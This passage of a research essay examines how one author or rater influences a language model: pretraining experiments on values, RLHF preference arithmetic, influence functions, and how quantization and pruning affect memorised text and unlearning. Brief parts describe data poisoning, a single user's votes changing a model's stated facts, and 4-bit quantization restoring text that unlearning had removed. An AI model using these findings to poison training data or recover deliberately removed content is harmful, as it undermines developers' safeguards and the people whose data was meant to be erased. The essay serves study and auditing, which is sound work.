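| Set in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
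| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn advise advocates to assert a position instead of describing a scene. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Both models preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning, so there were only two questions on which either could switch to that answer. Most of the fine-tuned Llama copies ended up less favourable to animals than the original. Passages with high certainty reduced its preference for the pro-welfare answer less than the uncertain versions did (from 0.774 to 0.688, compared with 0.496), but they didn't increase it.

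Many of the passages don't assert a position on animals either. The certain version of one says that sensors have conclusively confirmed a trapped animal, and the evaluative version of another praises the crew member who frees the animal. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a style of writing. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers in their test are slightly more declarative and the others more concessive, so training on confident sentences about any subject might favour the pro-welfare answers. A control with confident and hedged passages about an unrelated subject, such as plumbing, would test this.

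They first tried the two methods from the Wikipedia study on their matched passages, and both failed. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, MAGIC's estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They attribute MAGIC's earlier success to the contrast between text about animal welfare and text about something else. Perplexity seemed to show strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging, but these nearly vanished when the paired passages shared most of their animal-welfare words, because the model had learned vocabulary rather than a position. The perplexity result in the Wikipedia study could have the same explanation.

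### Does it take explicit argument?

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a large effect with the opposite style of writing. Their synthetic documents never said that anyone should care about animals, and presented welfare as something competent institutions consider. After training on about 3,000 of these documents, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent after training on questions and answers with similar content. A model can evidently pick up a value from text that never states it as a duty. But the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of style, and the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

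In another part of the study, three AI models wrote the training documents from identical templates. The scores were 46.7 percent with documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4 percent with those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 percent with those by Grok-4-Fast. Different writers given the same brief may therefore have quite different effects. But each score came from a single training run, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

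The best evidence that wording matters beyond topic comes from a study of government-scripted news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained news scripted by the Chinese government, the second contained unscripted news from state-controlled media with the same mix of topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web text. Every copy then went through ordinary post-training in English.

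After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. The unscripted news covered similar events, so the topic can't explain the whole difference between the two. The original model called China an autocracy, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that it was one.

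An individual has much less text to work with than a government. Waight and colleagues found passages overlapping with state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, of a public Chinese web corpus. Only 12 percent of these documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the influence probably comes through copies, as Goedecke would expect. The team thinks an institution has most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training data. Our author can repeat her key phrases, and she may gain an advantage if she writes in such a language.

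### A design for one author

None of these experiments isolates one person's effect on a model's values, but an auditor could combine their best features. The auditor would train small models from scratch on the same corpus, changing only one small part of it. In one group of models, that part contains our author's essays. In another, it contains essays by other writers who share her position, matched for topic, length, date and number of copies. In the last, it contains text on unrelated subjects. For any behaviour f, averaged over the models in each group,

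f with her essays − f with unrelated text = (f with her essays − f with her allies' essays) + (f with her allies' essays − f with unrelated text)

The first bracket measures what her essays add beyond essays by other people who argue the same case. The second measures the effect of her topic and position, regardless of author. Training another group of models on essays by her opponents would separate the effect of the topic from that of the position. Training a group on paraphrases of her essays would show how much depends on her wording. The rest of the corpus should keep its usual amount of writing on her subject. Otherwise, the auditor would be testing her influence as if nobody else had written about it.

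The dilution also needs to be realistic. To match her share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a 20-billion-token test corpus would include only about 3,600 tokens of her writing, or one or two essays. But if the number of documents matters more than their share, as it did in the poisoning experiments, this test would underestimate her influence. The auditor should therefore also train models on corpora of 5, 20 and 80 billion tokens that each include all her essays. If her effect falls by about three quarters each time the corpus quadruples, it depends on her share. If it hardly changes, the number of documents matters more, and she has a better chance of influencing a much larger model.

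The number of runs needed depends on how much f varies between seeds. By the rule used for influence scores, detecting an effect of half the standard deviation takes about 32 runs in each group. The auditor could also repeat the procedure with the essays of 19 other writers in her field, still testing the models on her positions. If nothing distinguishes her essays from theirs, hers have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift.

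The questions should concern positions she defends and most other writers on the subject don't. Some should raise the subject indirectly, since Brazilek and Dunn point out that people ask about diets and pets far more often than about animal welfare. The auditor can compare the probabilities the models assign to prepared answers that match in vocabulary, length and sentence structure. The models should also write their own answers, for people to judge without knowing which model wrote them. Every model should go through the same post-training before the test, because Alexander expects that stage to overwhelm whatever the corpus taught. Each model should answer both with and without reasoning, since reasoning changed Liu and colleagues' results.

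If her essays and her allies' essays shift the answers equally, the model has learned their shared position, and probably would have without her. If only hers shift the answers, and the effect appears with most seeds and survives paraphrasing, her arguments caused the shift.

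## Judging how much one rater's preferences count

A rater can change what a model recommends without writing any of its training text, by choosing between two answers to the same question. Developers call training on such choices reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple case, one rater's effect can be calculated by hand.

### From a choice to a reward

The reward model gives each answer a score, its reward. To learn these scores from choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

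probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if a share p of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is

reward gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

For a 60/40 split, the reward gap is ln(1.5), or 0.405. It is the same whether 60 percent of the raters always preferred A or every rater picked A six times in ten, so the reward alone can't distinguish the two cases.

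### From a reward to an answer

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the goal as maximising

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. With only two possible answers, making A slightly more likely gains the reward gap and costs β times the change so far in the logarithm of the odds. The best point is where the gain equals the cost:

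new odds of A to B = starting odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and raters split 60/40 for A. At a β of 1, the new odds of A are e^0.405, or 1.5, so the model also splits 60/40. At a β of 0.1, the exponent is 4.05 and the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives B only about 2 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of raters preferred it.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse." In the limiting case, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates as a theorem, a model trained with no penalty always gives the answer with the highest reward. If raters split 51/49 between two answers, the model would never give the one the 49 percent preferred.

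The same formula gives the effect of one rater. Suppose she supplies 5 percent of the comparisons and always chooses A, while the other raters split evenly. Then A wins 52.5 percent of the comparisons and the reward gap is 0.10. At a β of 0.1, the model chooses A about 73 percent of the time. Without her it would choose A 50 percent of the time, so she raises A's share by about 23 percentage points.

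| Raters sharing the work equally | One rater's share | Reward gap | Answers at β = 1 | Answers at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.100 | 52.5/47.5 | 73/27 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 0.050 | 51.3/48.7 | 62/38 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.010 | 50.3/49.7 | 52.5/47.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 50.0/50.0 | 50.2/49.8 |

A rater on the losing side has less effect in absolute terms. If the others split 60/40 for A and her 5 percent all favors B, the model gives B 5.6 percent of the time at a β of 0.1, compared with 1.7 percent without her.

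### What the examples assume

Equal starting odds are the least realistic assumption. If the starting model gives A nine times as often as B and raters prefer B by 60/40, a β of 1 leaves the odds at 6 to 1 for A, so the model still gives the less popular answer 86 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers with two small models and found that the starting model's preference for one answer over the other was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect this is because the answers differ in length, and a longer answer is usually less probable. If the starting model never gives a particular answer, approval from raters cannot raise that answer's odds above zero.

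The examples also assume that everyone rates the same pair, that the reward model fits their choices exactly, and that training reaches its best point. In practice, a reward model generalises, so a rater's choices about medical questions may shift the rewards for legal ones. Developers may also stop training early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point than the formula predicts.

Finally, the examples treat a rater's preference as fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions change a rater's state, and with it her choices, in ways that persist through the reward model. If so, some of her influence on a model could reflect a tiring shift instead of her values. An auditor could check for this by having her rate some of the same pairs again on another day.

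### Who the raters are

Papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 describe very different ways of choosing raters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' rankings with those of its own researchers and used 75 percent agreement as a soft cut-off (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, without screening them for agreement, and banned a small number whose work was very poor.

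*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) collects figures from earlier publications. Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers, while Anthropic's were largely white. The agreement rates were 76 percent at OpenAI and 63 percent at Anthropic. These figures are historical and may not describe the people who rate answers for either company today.

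Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models serving billions of people are trained on the preferences of a few thousand raters, with hundreds of thousands of judgements at most. The public comparison dataset that Xiao and colleagues used has 112,000 training examples. One rater would have to supply 5,600 of them to reach the 5 percent in the worked example, though she could reach it far more easily on a narrow subject that few other raters saw.

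Companies have become less open since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 13 developers disclose on 100 items, including where they get new human-made data and what instructions they give the workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. So a rater who knows how many comparisons she made often won't know the total, which she needs to calculate her share.

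Some companies also train on the votes of ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user's votes could change what a model with 7 billion weights states as fact. But in their main test, those votes made up 10 percent of 2,000 training examples, and no single user of a popular service is likely to supply that large a share.

### Measuring the influence of ratings

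In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues applied the influence formula to a reward model. They used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data and planted a bias by reversing some of the choices. They reversed 6.56 percent in one version to favour longer answers, and 4.17 percent in another to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user.

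The team then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and calculated how much each comparison raised or lowered its error on a separate set of trusted comparisons. The preferred answers in that set were helpful and short for the length bias test, and helpful and objective for the sycophancy test. The team suspected comparisons that raised the error of being biased.

The method's AUROC for telling reversed comparisons from untouched ones was 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Guessing would give 0.5. Other scoring methods, such as the distance from the trusted examples or the reward model's uncertainty, reached about 0.6. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly, caught fewer of the reversed comparisons at the same false positive rate. GPT-4o came closest on length, trailing by 5.3 percent.

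Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original data, without planted reversals. Human judges considered 47 of the 100 comparisons it ranked most suspect mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. They considered only 13 of 100 random comparisons mislabelled. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough for good detection, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted comparisons from another dataset, the AUROC for length fell to 0.62.

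This is good evidence that the scores can find a known kind of bias. But the team scored comparisons individually, not by rater, and did not measure how removing one person would change the final language model. Also, if the trusted set contains only the majority's choices, a rater's unusual but sincere preferences will look mislabelled. In a further experiment, the team used influence scores to move a simulated non-expert's priorities towards those of a simulated expert. A company could use the same method to make its raters more alike.

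To audit one rater, an auditor could choose test pairs on which the rater disagrees with most people, and take the reward gap on those pairs as the behaviour f. Adding up the influence scores of all her comparisons gives a first estimate of her effect on it. For ratings, though, retraining is also realistic. Min and colleagues trained their reward model on a single graphics processor, so an auditor with the data could train several copies with her comparisons and several without. If the earlier assumptions hold, a change in the reward gap shifts the logarithm of the answer odds by that change divided by β. The auditor could check those assumptions with a few full training runs of the language model.

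### What a rating is for

Whether 98/2 is a fair result of a 60/40 vote depends on why the developer asked the raters. Coyne distinguishes three purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension view, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the designers may overrule her or remove her from the pool. The InstructGPT paper describes the work this way and says that the model was being aligned to the researchers' own preferences. On this view, a minority rater has no grounds for complaint if her preferences disappear from the model, because nobody asked for them.

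On the evidence view, a rating helps to establish something the designers don't already know, and its weight depends on what that is. If the question is whether an answer contains a factual error, majority voting can be a good way to cancel out individual mistakes. A dissenter with relevant knowledge should still count for more than one vote, for example when she belongs to a group that the answer would harm in a way outsiders fail to notice. If the question is what the community thinks, the 40 percent minority is part of the finding, so a model whose answers split 98/2 doesn't reflect the ratings accurately.

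On the authority view, raters have some right to decide how the model behaves, much as a jury or a small legislature does. Coyne argues that this right belongs to a random or representative group, not to a lone rater, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decision. A minority rater then has a claim to a fair procedure but not to a particular result. Majority rule may be fair to her if she has a chance of winning other votes, and some people would also guarantee small groups a minimum of influence.

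Developers often mix these purposes. Coyne cites an instruction to InstructGPT raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether raters should apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. Raters may interpret this differently, and the reward model then blends their ratings. A company may also present its model as reflecting the public while screening raters for agreement with its staff. Minority views are then missing before the reward model receives any comparisons, and no analysis of the ratings will detect their absence.

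Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of a rating and choosing a purpose for each. For instance, a developer could treat factual accuracy as a matter for experts and offensiveness as a question about the community.

### Keeping a minority's preference

The simplest remedy is to give minority ratings more weight. In the 60/40 example at a β of 0.1, counting each choice of B 1.44 times would bring the answers back to 60/40. But the result is very sensitive to the weight. At 1.6, the split would be 34/66, with most answers going against the majority. The developer also has to decide which disagreements deserve extra weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found in two datasets that raters' demographic, psychological and behavioural traits hardly predict how inconsistent they are. Screening or weighting raters by such traits would therefore be a poor way to separate sincere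 dissent from carelessness.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *When Preferences Diverge*, giving less weight to ratings that look like minority ones when training image generators. When they reversed 20 percent of the choices at random, a standard quality score fell from 0.16 to 0.00, erasing about half of the gain from training on preferences. But random reversals imitate mistakes, and the team acknowledges that real minority ratings are distributed differently. For one pair of pictures, 18 of 25 people preferred the left and seven the right. A method that suppresses minority ratings would treat those seven choices much like accidental clicks.

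Xiao and colleagues keep the ratings but replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The optimal model's odds of giving one answer over another then equal e^(reward gap), whatever the starting model preferred, so a 60/40 vote gives 60/40 answers. In its plain form, the method ruined the writing of the smaller of two test models, raising its perplexity from about 7 to over 2,300, because it also spread probability over meaningless text. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent on Llama-2-7B and 41 percent on OPT-1.3B, but it can't restore a preference that the reward model has already lost.

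Developers can also learn a separate reward for each person or group. Coyne describes jury learning, which predicts each rater's judgement and lets the developer choose whose judgements to use and in what proportions. Its inventors report that giving proper weight to minority groups lowered the measured accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier. They take this as a sign that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so someone has to choose whose judgements to follow. *ComPO* (2024) trains a language model on preferences labelled with the Reddit community they came from, so the same question can get different answers for different communities.

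Grouping raters increases one rater's share, just as a narrow topic increases an author's. Someone who supplies 0.5 percent of all comparisons might supply 10 percent of those from her community. If the other raters split evenly, a model trained on her community's reward at a β of 0.1 would favour her preferred answer 88/12, compared with 52.5/47.5 for a model trained on the reward from all raters. She gains this influence only over answers given to her own community.

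Personalized models are the extreme case because they are adapted to one person's preferences. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) found that a few examples of how a person wants a task done give a strong signal of that person's preferences, though the adapted models tended to forget some general abilities. *UPSHIFT* (2026) adds a direction representing the user's preferences to the model's internal activity as it answers, without changing its weights. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks, and systems that can serve thousands of small personal add-ons from one processor.

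Personalization only partly helps someone who wants to persist in a model, because it gives her preferences full weight in her own conversations but none in anyone else's. If those preferences are stored in a separate file, the developer can delete them without changing the model, which is useful for someone who wants to be forgotten.

The broader objections concern the public. A model that can predict what persuades someone can manipulate her, and one that always agrees with her can keep her from changing her mind. If every user has a different model, outsiders will find it harder to audit any of them. Gârbacea accepts these risks and proposes letting tone, format and level of detail vary while keeping factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. The hardest cases, such as the treatment of animals, fall in a middle category where she allows personalization only with safeguards.

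Changing the voting rule is another possibility, though the case for it is mainly theoretical. Bradley-Terry already acts as a voting rule. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so it wins under majority rule. But B beats C by 100 to 0. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fitted rewards follow the total number of wins, which is 149 for B, 102 for A and 49 for C. The reward model therefore ranks the minority's favourite, B, first. Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, but takes from it that every way of combining preferences involves a choice of values.

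### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare the answers. According to Coyne, early studies found that this roughly matches or beats human feedback on benchmarks and costs much less. In Constitutional AI, the rating model follows a set of written principles called a constitution. Wan and colleagues write that several companies said in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data.

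Under this arrangement, an individual rater has no comparisons to remove, so her share is zero. Other people's judgements still affect the model. The designers choose the principles, which Coyne regards as a form of extension. When the model decides whether an answer is "harmful", it relies on how people used that word in its pretraining text, so an essayist whose work is in that text may still have a small influence. If an older model now does the rating, people who rated answers for it may also affect the newer model, since traits can pass through a model's outputs.

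Two variants give the public a larger role. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public selects the principles. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts principles from people's ratings. Those principles can capture a rater's choices only as far as the choices fit a rule that can be written down, so an unusual preference that she can't put into words, or that few others share, is likely to be lost.

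Unlike a rating, which slightly shifts the odds of some answers, a vote on a principle usually changes nothing but occasionally changes a rule that applies to every answer. If 1,000 other people each vote for or against a principle by coin toss, the chance of a tie that one more person would break is about 2.5 percent. With a clear majority on either side, the chance is close to zero. An auditor can still measure the principle's effect by having the model rate the same answers with and without it, then training on each set of ratings, but attributing that effect to one participant requires a record of the vote.

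## Checking what survives quantization and pruning

According to *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026), developers quantize almost every language model before deploying it, so the copy people use usually differs from the trained original. Test results from the original weights may not apply to that copy, because compression can destroy a passage that the original model could recite or bring back one that the developer had tried to remove.

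### How rounding changes the weights

The simplest form of quantization, called round-to-nearest, works on a group of weights at a time. For N bits, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rule as

step = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N − 1)

rounded weight = step × (weight ÷ step, rounded to a whole number)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −1 to 1. Quantizing to four bits gives 16 levels and a step of 0.125. A weight of 0.30 is 2.4 steps from zero, which rounds to 2, so it becomes 0.25. Eight bits give 256 levels and a step of about 0.008, and the same weight becomes 0.297.

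Other methods choose the levels more carefully. NF4, a common 4-bit format, puts more of its 16 levels where most weights lie. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to round the weights in a way that changes the model's output as little as possible. The sample is usually general text such as Wikipedia, so neither method specifically protects one author's passages.

An auditor has to test what memorized text is left after a model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, because rounding doesn't rearrange that text to fit the smaller space. In principle, the 4-bit model has room for everything the original memorized. Each weight can hold up to 4 bits of information, slightly more than the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured as the limit on memorization.

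### Testing the same passages twice

The auditor runs the extraction test on the original model and on the quantized copy, with the same passages, controls and settings. Testing each model on different passages would distort the comparison, because a model has memorized some passages much better than others. Always choosing the most probable next token also removes the randomness of sampling.

A badly damaged model can't recite anything, so the auditor also needs to measure general capability at each precision, for example by perplexity on ordinary text. If perplexity barely changes but the model stops reciting the author's passages, the rounding has mainly affected memorized text.

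Where the weights are available, the auditor can also detect partial losses, including in passages that neither version recites:

loss specific to her text = fall in log-probability on her passages − fall on the control passages

If the log-probability falls by 0.30 per token on her passages and 0.10 on the controls, general damage accounts for 0.10 and the other 0.20 is specific to her text.

To measure one person's influence on a behaviour, such as which side of a dispute the model favours, the auditor should quantize both the model trained with her material and the one trained without it. If only one were quantized, the difference between them would include the effects of rounding as well as her influence.

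### What 4-bit Pythia models could still recite

Sasi tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. These models suit the test because their training data is public and researchers have published lists of 64-token passages that each model memorized. Sasi gave a model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted a success only if the model's next 32 tokens matched the passage exactly. Sasi used the same passages for every precision level of a given model. Sasi also measured perplexity on two collections of text, one of them a sample of the training corpus.

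Without rounding, the models reproduced only 76 to 83 percent of the listed passages, so the table gives the share that survived relative to that starting point. "Capability kept" is the perplexity before rounding divided by the perplexity after it, measured on the training corpus. FP4 is a cruder 4-bit format than NF4.

| Weights in the model | Format | Passages kept | Capability kept | Selectivity |
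|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 8-bit | 97% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 160 million | NF4 | 39% | 71% | 2.7 |
| 160 million | FP4 | 23% | 58% | 2.7 |
| 410 million | 8-bit | 97% | 99% | 2.6 |
| 410 million | NF4 | 27% | 58% | 2.4 |
| 410 million | FP4 | 16% | 43% | 2.2 |
| 1 billion | 8-bit | 99.5% | 99.7% | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | NF4 | 72% | 96% | 8.0 |
| 1 billion | FP4 | 55% | 91% | 6.3 |

Selectivity compares how fast the two quantities fall:

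selectivity = log(share of passages kept) ÷ log(share of capability kept)

For the largest model in NF4, this is log(0.718) ÷ log(0.959), or about 8. A value above 1 means recitation fell faster than capability, which happened in every row. Sasi's separate round-to-nearest program produced the same pattern. At 4 bits, 21 percent of passages survived in the 410-million-weight model and 60 percent in the largest. The losses also went beyond a few borderline passages. In the 410-million-weight model, the average correct run fell from about 28 of the 32 tokens to about 12 in NF4.

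Sasi suggests that memorized passages depend on finely tuned weights, while general capability is spread more redundantly through the model. The selectivity figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because an exact match requires 32 correct tokens in a row, whereas perplexity averages over single tokens. A model that got each token right 99 percent of the time, independently, would complete only about 72 percent of the passages. The ratio is also unstable when capability hardly changes. The largest model's perplexity rose from 7.58 to 7.90 in NF4, and if it had risen to 7.80 instead, the selectivity would have been nearly 12. An auditor should report the two shares as well as their ratio.

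Sasi also concludes that more memorized text survives as models get larger, but in the NF4 results the middle-sized model kept less than the smallest. The results fit overall loss of capability better than they fit model size. Across all eight 4-bit tests, including those with Sasi's own program, the versions that kept more capability also kept more memorized passages, with one tiny exception. This suggests that large models that lose little capability at 4 bits would keep most of what they can recite, but that is an extrapolation. The study was done by one independent researcher and covers one family of models, the largest of which is ten to a hundred times smaller than models in common use.

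For a single author, the uncertainty is greater still. If the original model recites 12 of her passages and 72 percent usually survive, anywhere from 6 to 11 could easily survive in her case. The study also covers only passages a model could already recite, so its results don't apply to essays the model learned from but can't recite.

### Why membership tests suggest more protection

The results for membership inference are more reassuring. Sasi cites work by Haque and colleagues (2025) on models of computer code, and *Bits for Privacy* (2025) on image classifiers, in which lower precision made membership tests less successful.

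These results and the Pythia results can both be right. Rounding disturbs all of a model's predictions, which can hide the small differences that a membership test relies on. But the model can still recite a passage as long as the correct token remains the most probable one. If rounding lowers that token's probability from 95 to 70 percent, the loss on it rises sevenfold, but the model still outputs it.

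Membership studies also use different texts from Sasi's. They usually average over training texts in general, most of which the model has barely memorized, while Sasi started with passages the models were known to recite. So a membership test that turns negative after quantization is weak evidence that the model no longer retains our author's text.

Compression can even increase leakage under some assumptions about what an attacker can access, according to a finding by Li and colleagues (2026) that Sasi cites. For example, someone who has both the original and the compressed model could compare their predictions for a text and use the difference as extra evidence that the text was in the training data.

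### Pruning and rare examples

Pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that pruned image classifiers kept nearly all of their overall accuracy but did disproportionately badly on a small set of unusual images. This result fits Feldman's argument about rare cases.

An average score can hide such a loss. If 1 percent of test questions concern rare subjects and pruning cuts accuracy on them from 60 to 30 percent, the overall score falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Our author's facts about a fishing port could disappear without visibly changing the benchmark scores a developer publishes.

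Later research has looked at memorization directly. Sasi cites work by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which pruning reduced it, and the Pythia results suggest that rounding does too. A pruned model may still contain a person's text, since Sasi's largest model kept most of its memorized passages even though it lost them faster than it lost capability.

An auditor can repeat the before-and-after test with, say, 10, 30 and 50 percent of the weights removed. Developers often train a pruned model a little more to repair the damage, so the auditor should test it before and after this extra training. For distilled models, the auditor should use the tests for successor models instead.

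### How quantization can undo unlearning

For someone who wants her material removed, a greater concern is that quantization can reverse unlearning.

Two common unlearning methods are gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. Gradient ascent reverses the training objective on the unwanted text, making that text less probable. Negative preference optimization treats the text as a rejected answer and makes smaller updates as the text becomes less probable. Either method alone can ruin the model, so developers usually add a second objective that either trains the model on material it should retain or penalises changes in its predictions on that material.

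Developers also change the weights very little during unlearning. Zhang and colleagues report that a standard unlearning benchmark, MUSE, uses a maximum learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

Rounding can erase a change that small. In the earlier example, with a step of 0.125, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. Both values round to 0.25, so the quantized model is the same as it would be without the edit. If unlearning had moved the weight to 0.32, past the boundary at 0.3125, it would have rounded to 0.375. With 8 bits, 0.30 rounds to 0.297 and 0.31 rounds to 0.3125, so even the smaller edit survives.

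In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the 7 billion weights of a Llama 2 model. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83 percent of the weights did not change. After quantization to 4 bits, more than 99.9 percent of the weights had the same value as in the original model quantized the same way.

That percentage makes the explanation look simpler than it is. At 8 bits, 99 percent of the weights also rounded to the same value, yet Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning mostly survives at 8 bits. The other 1 percent, about 70 million weights, may be enough to preserve it. Mishra and Mehreen also used one range of levels for each weight matrix or for the entire model, which makes the steps between levels wider than using a separate range for each small group of weights.

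### How much came back

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, each with and without the second objective, on models trained on the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. The verbatim score measures how much of the true text the model reproduces when it continues a passage, from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions.

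| Model | Novels, full precision | Novels, 4 bits | News, full precision | News, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Trained without the material | 14.3 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 | 14.1 | 33.8 |

The unlearned model looked like one that had never trained on the novels when it ran at full precision, but at 4 bits it reproduced them almost as well as the original model did at 4 bits. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as simple rounding. Gradient ascent without a second objective showed no recovery, but only because it had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

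For all the methods with a second objective, Zhang and colleagues report that models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 percent at 4 bits. These averages don't subtract the score of a model that never trained on the material, which can be well above zero. A measure closer to the definition of a trace is

share of the trace left = (unlearned − trained without) ÷ (original − trained without)

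with all three models at the same precision. For the novels this gives about zero at full precision and 86 percent at 4 bits. For the news articles at 4 bits it gives 97 percent.

### Unlearning methods that claim to resist quantization

An obvious remedy is to make larger edits. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which raises the learning rate but changes only the parts of the network with the steepest gradients on the unwanted text. In the example from the table, it lowered the 4-bit model's score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the score of a model trained without them. But the results depended heavily on the settings. When they combined SURE with gradient ascent and continued training on retained material, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

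Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning leaves the model at a point where small changes to its weights quickly bring the forgotten text back but affect its other knowledge less. Their method simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

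The newer method was tested on the same benchmark with several ways of quantizing. In the news example, it lowered the 4-bit verbatim score from 33.8 to 22.2, so the share of the trace left fell from 97 to about 24 percent. SURE did better on this measure, with 19.3 and about 5 percent left, but the newer method preserved more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, scoring 38.9 to SURE's 32.5. With AWQ and GPTQ, the newer method's verbatim scores were 26.0 and 23.5, so its success depends partly on the quantizer.

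In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) also restrict the edits to a few layers, chosen by how strongly each affects the unwanted material compared with other material. They ran their 4-bit test on a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a set of invented facts. On a scale from 0 to 10, the memorization score was 5.80 before unlearning and 1.24 after, then rose to 2.44 at 4 bits. SURE combined with negative preference optimization scored 2.42 at 4 bits, so the new method had no advantage in forgetting, though it kept slightly more of the other knowledge. Ranjan and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees erasure.

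Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and train small additional matrices. This allows a higher learning rate with less damage to the rest of the model. They merge these matrices into the weights before rounding. At 4 bits, this often preserved the model's other knowledge better than ordinary unlearning did.

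The paper is less useful as a test of resistance to recovery, because most of its comparisons showed no recovery. After ordinary unlearning with negative preference optimization and continued training on retained material, the score on the novels fell from 54.6 to 41.2 when the model was quantized to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues used the same combination on the same benchmark and saw the score rise from 0.4 to 66.0. Recovery therefore seems to depend on how a developer ran the unlearning, including how much the model had forgotten before quantization.

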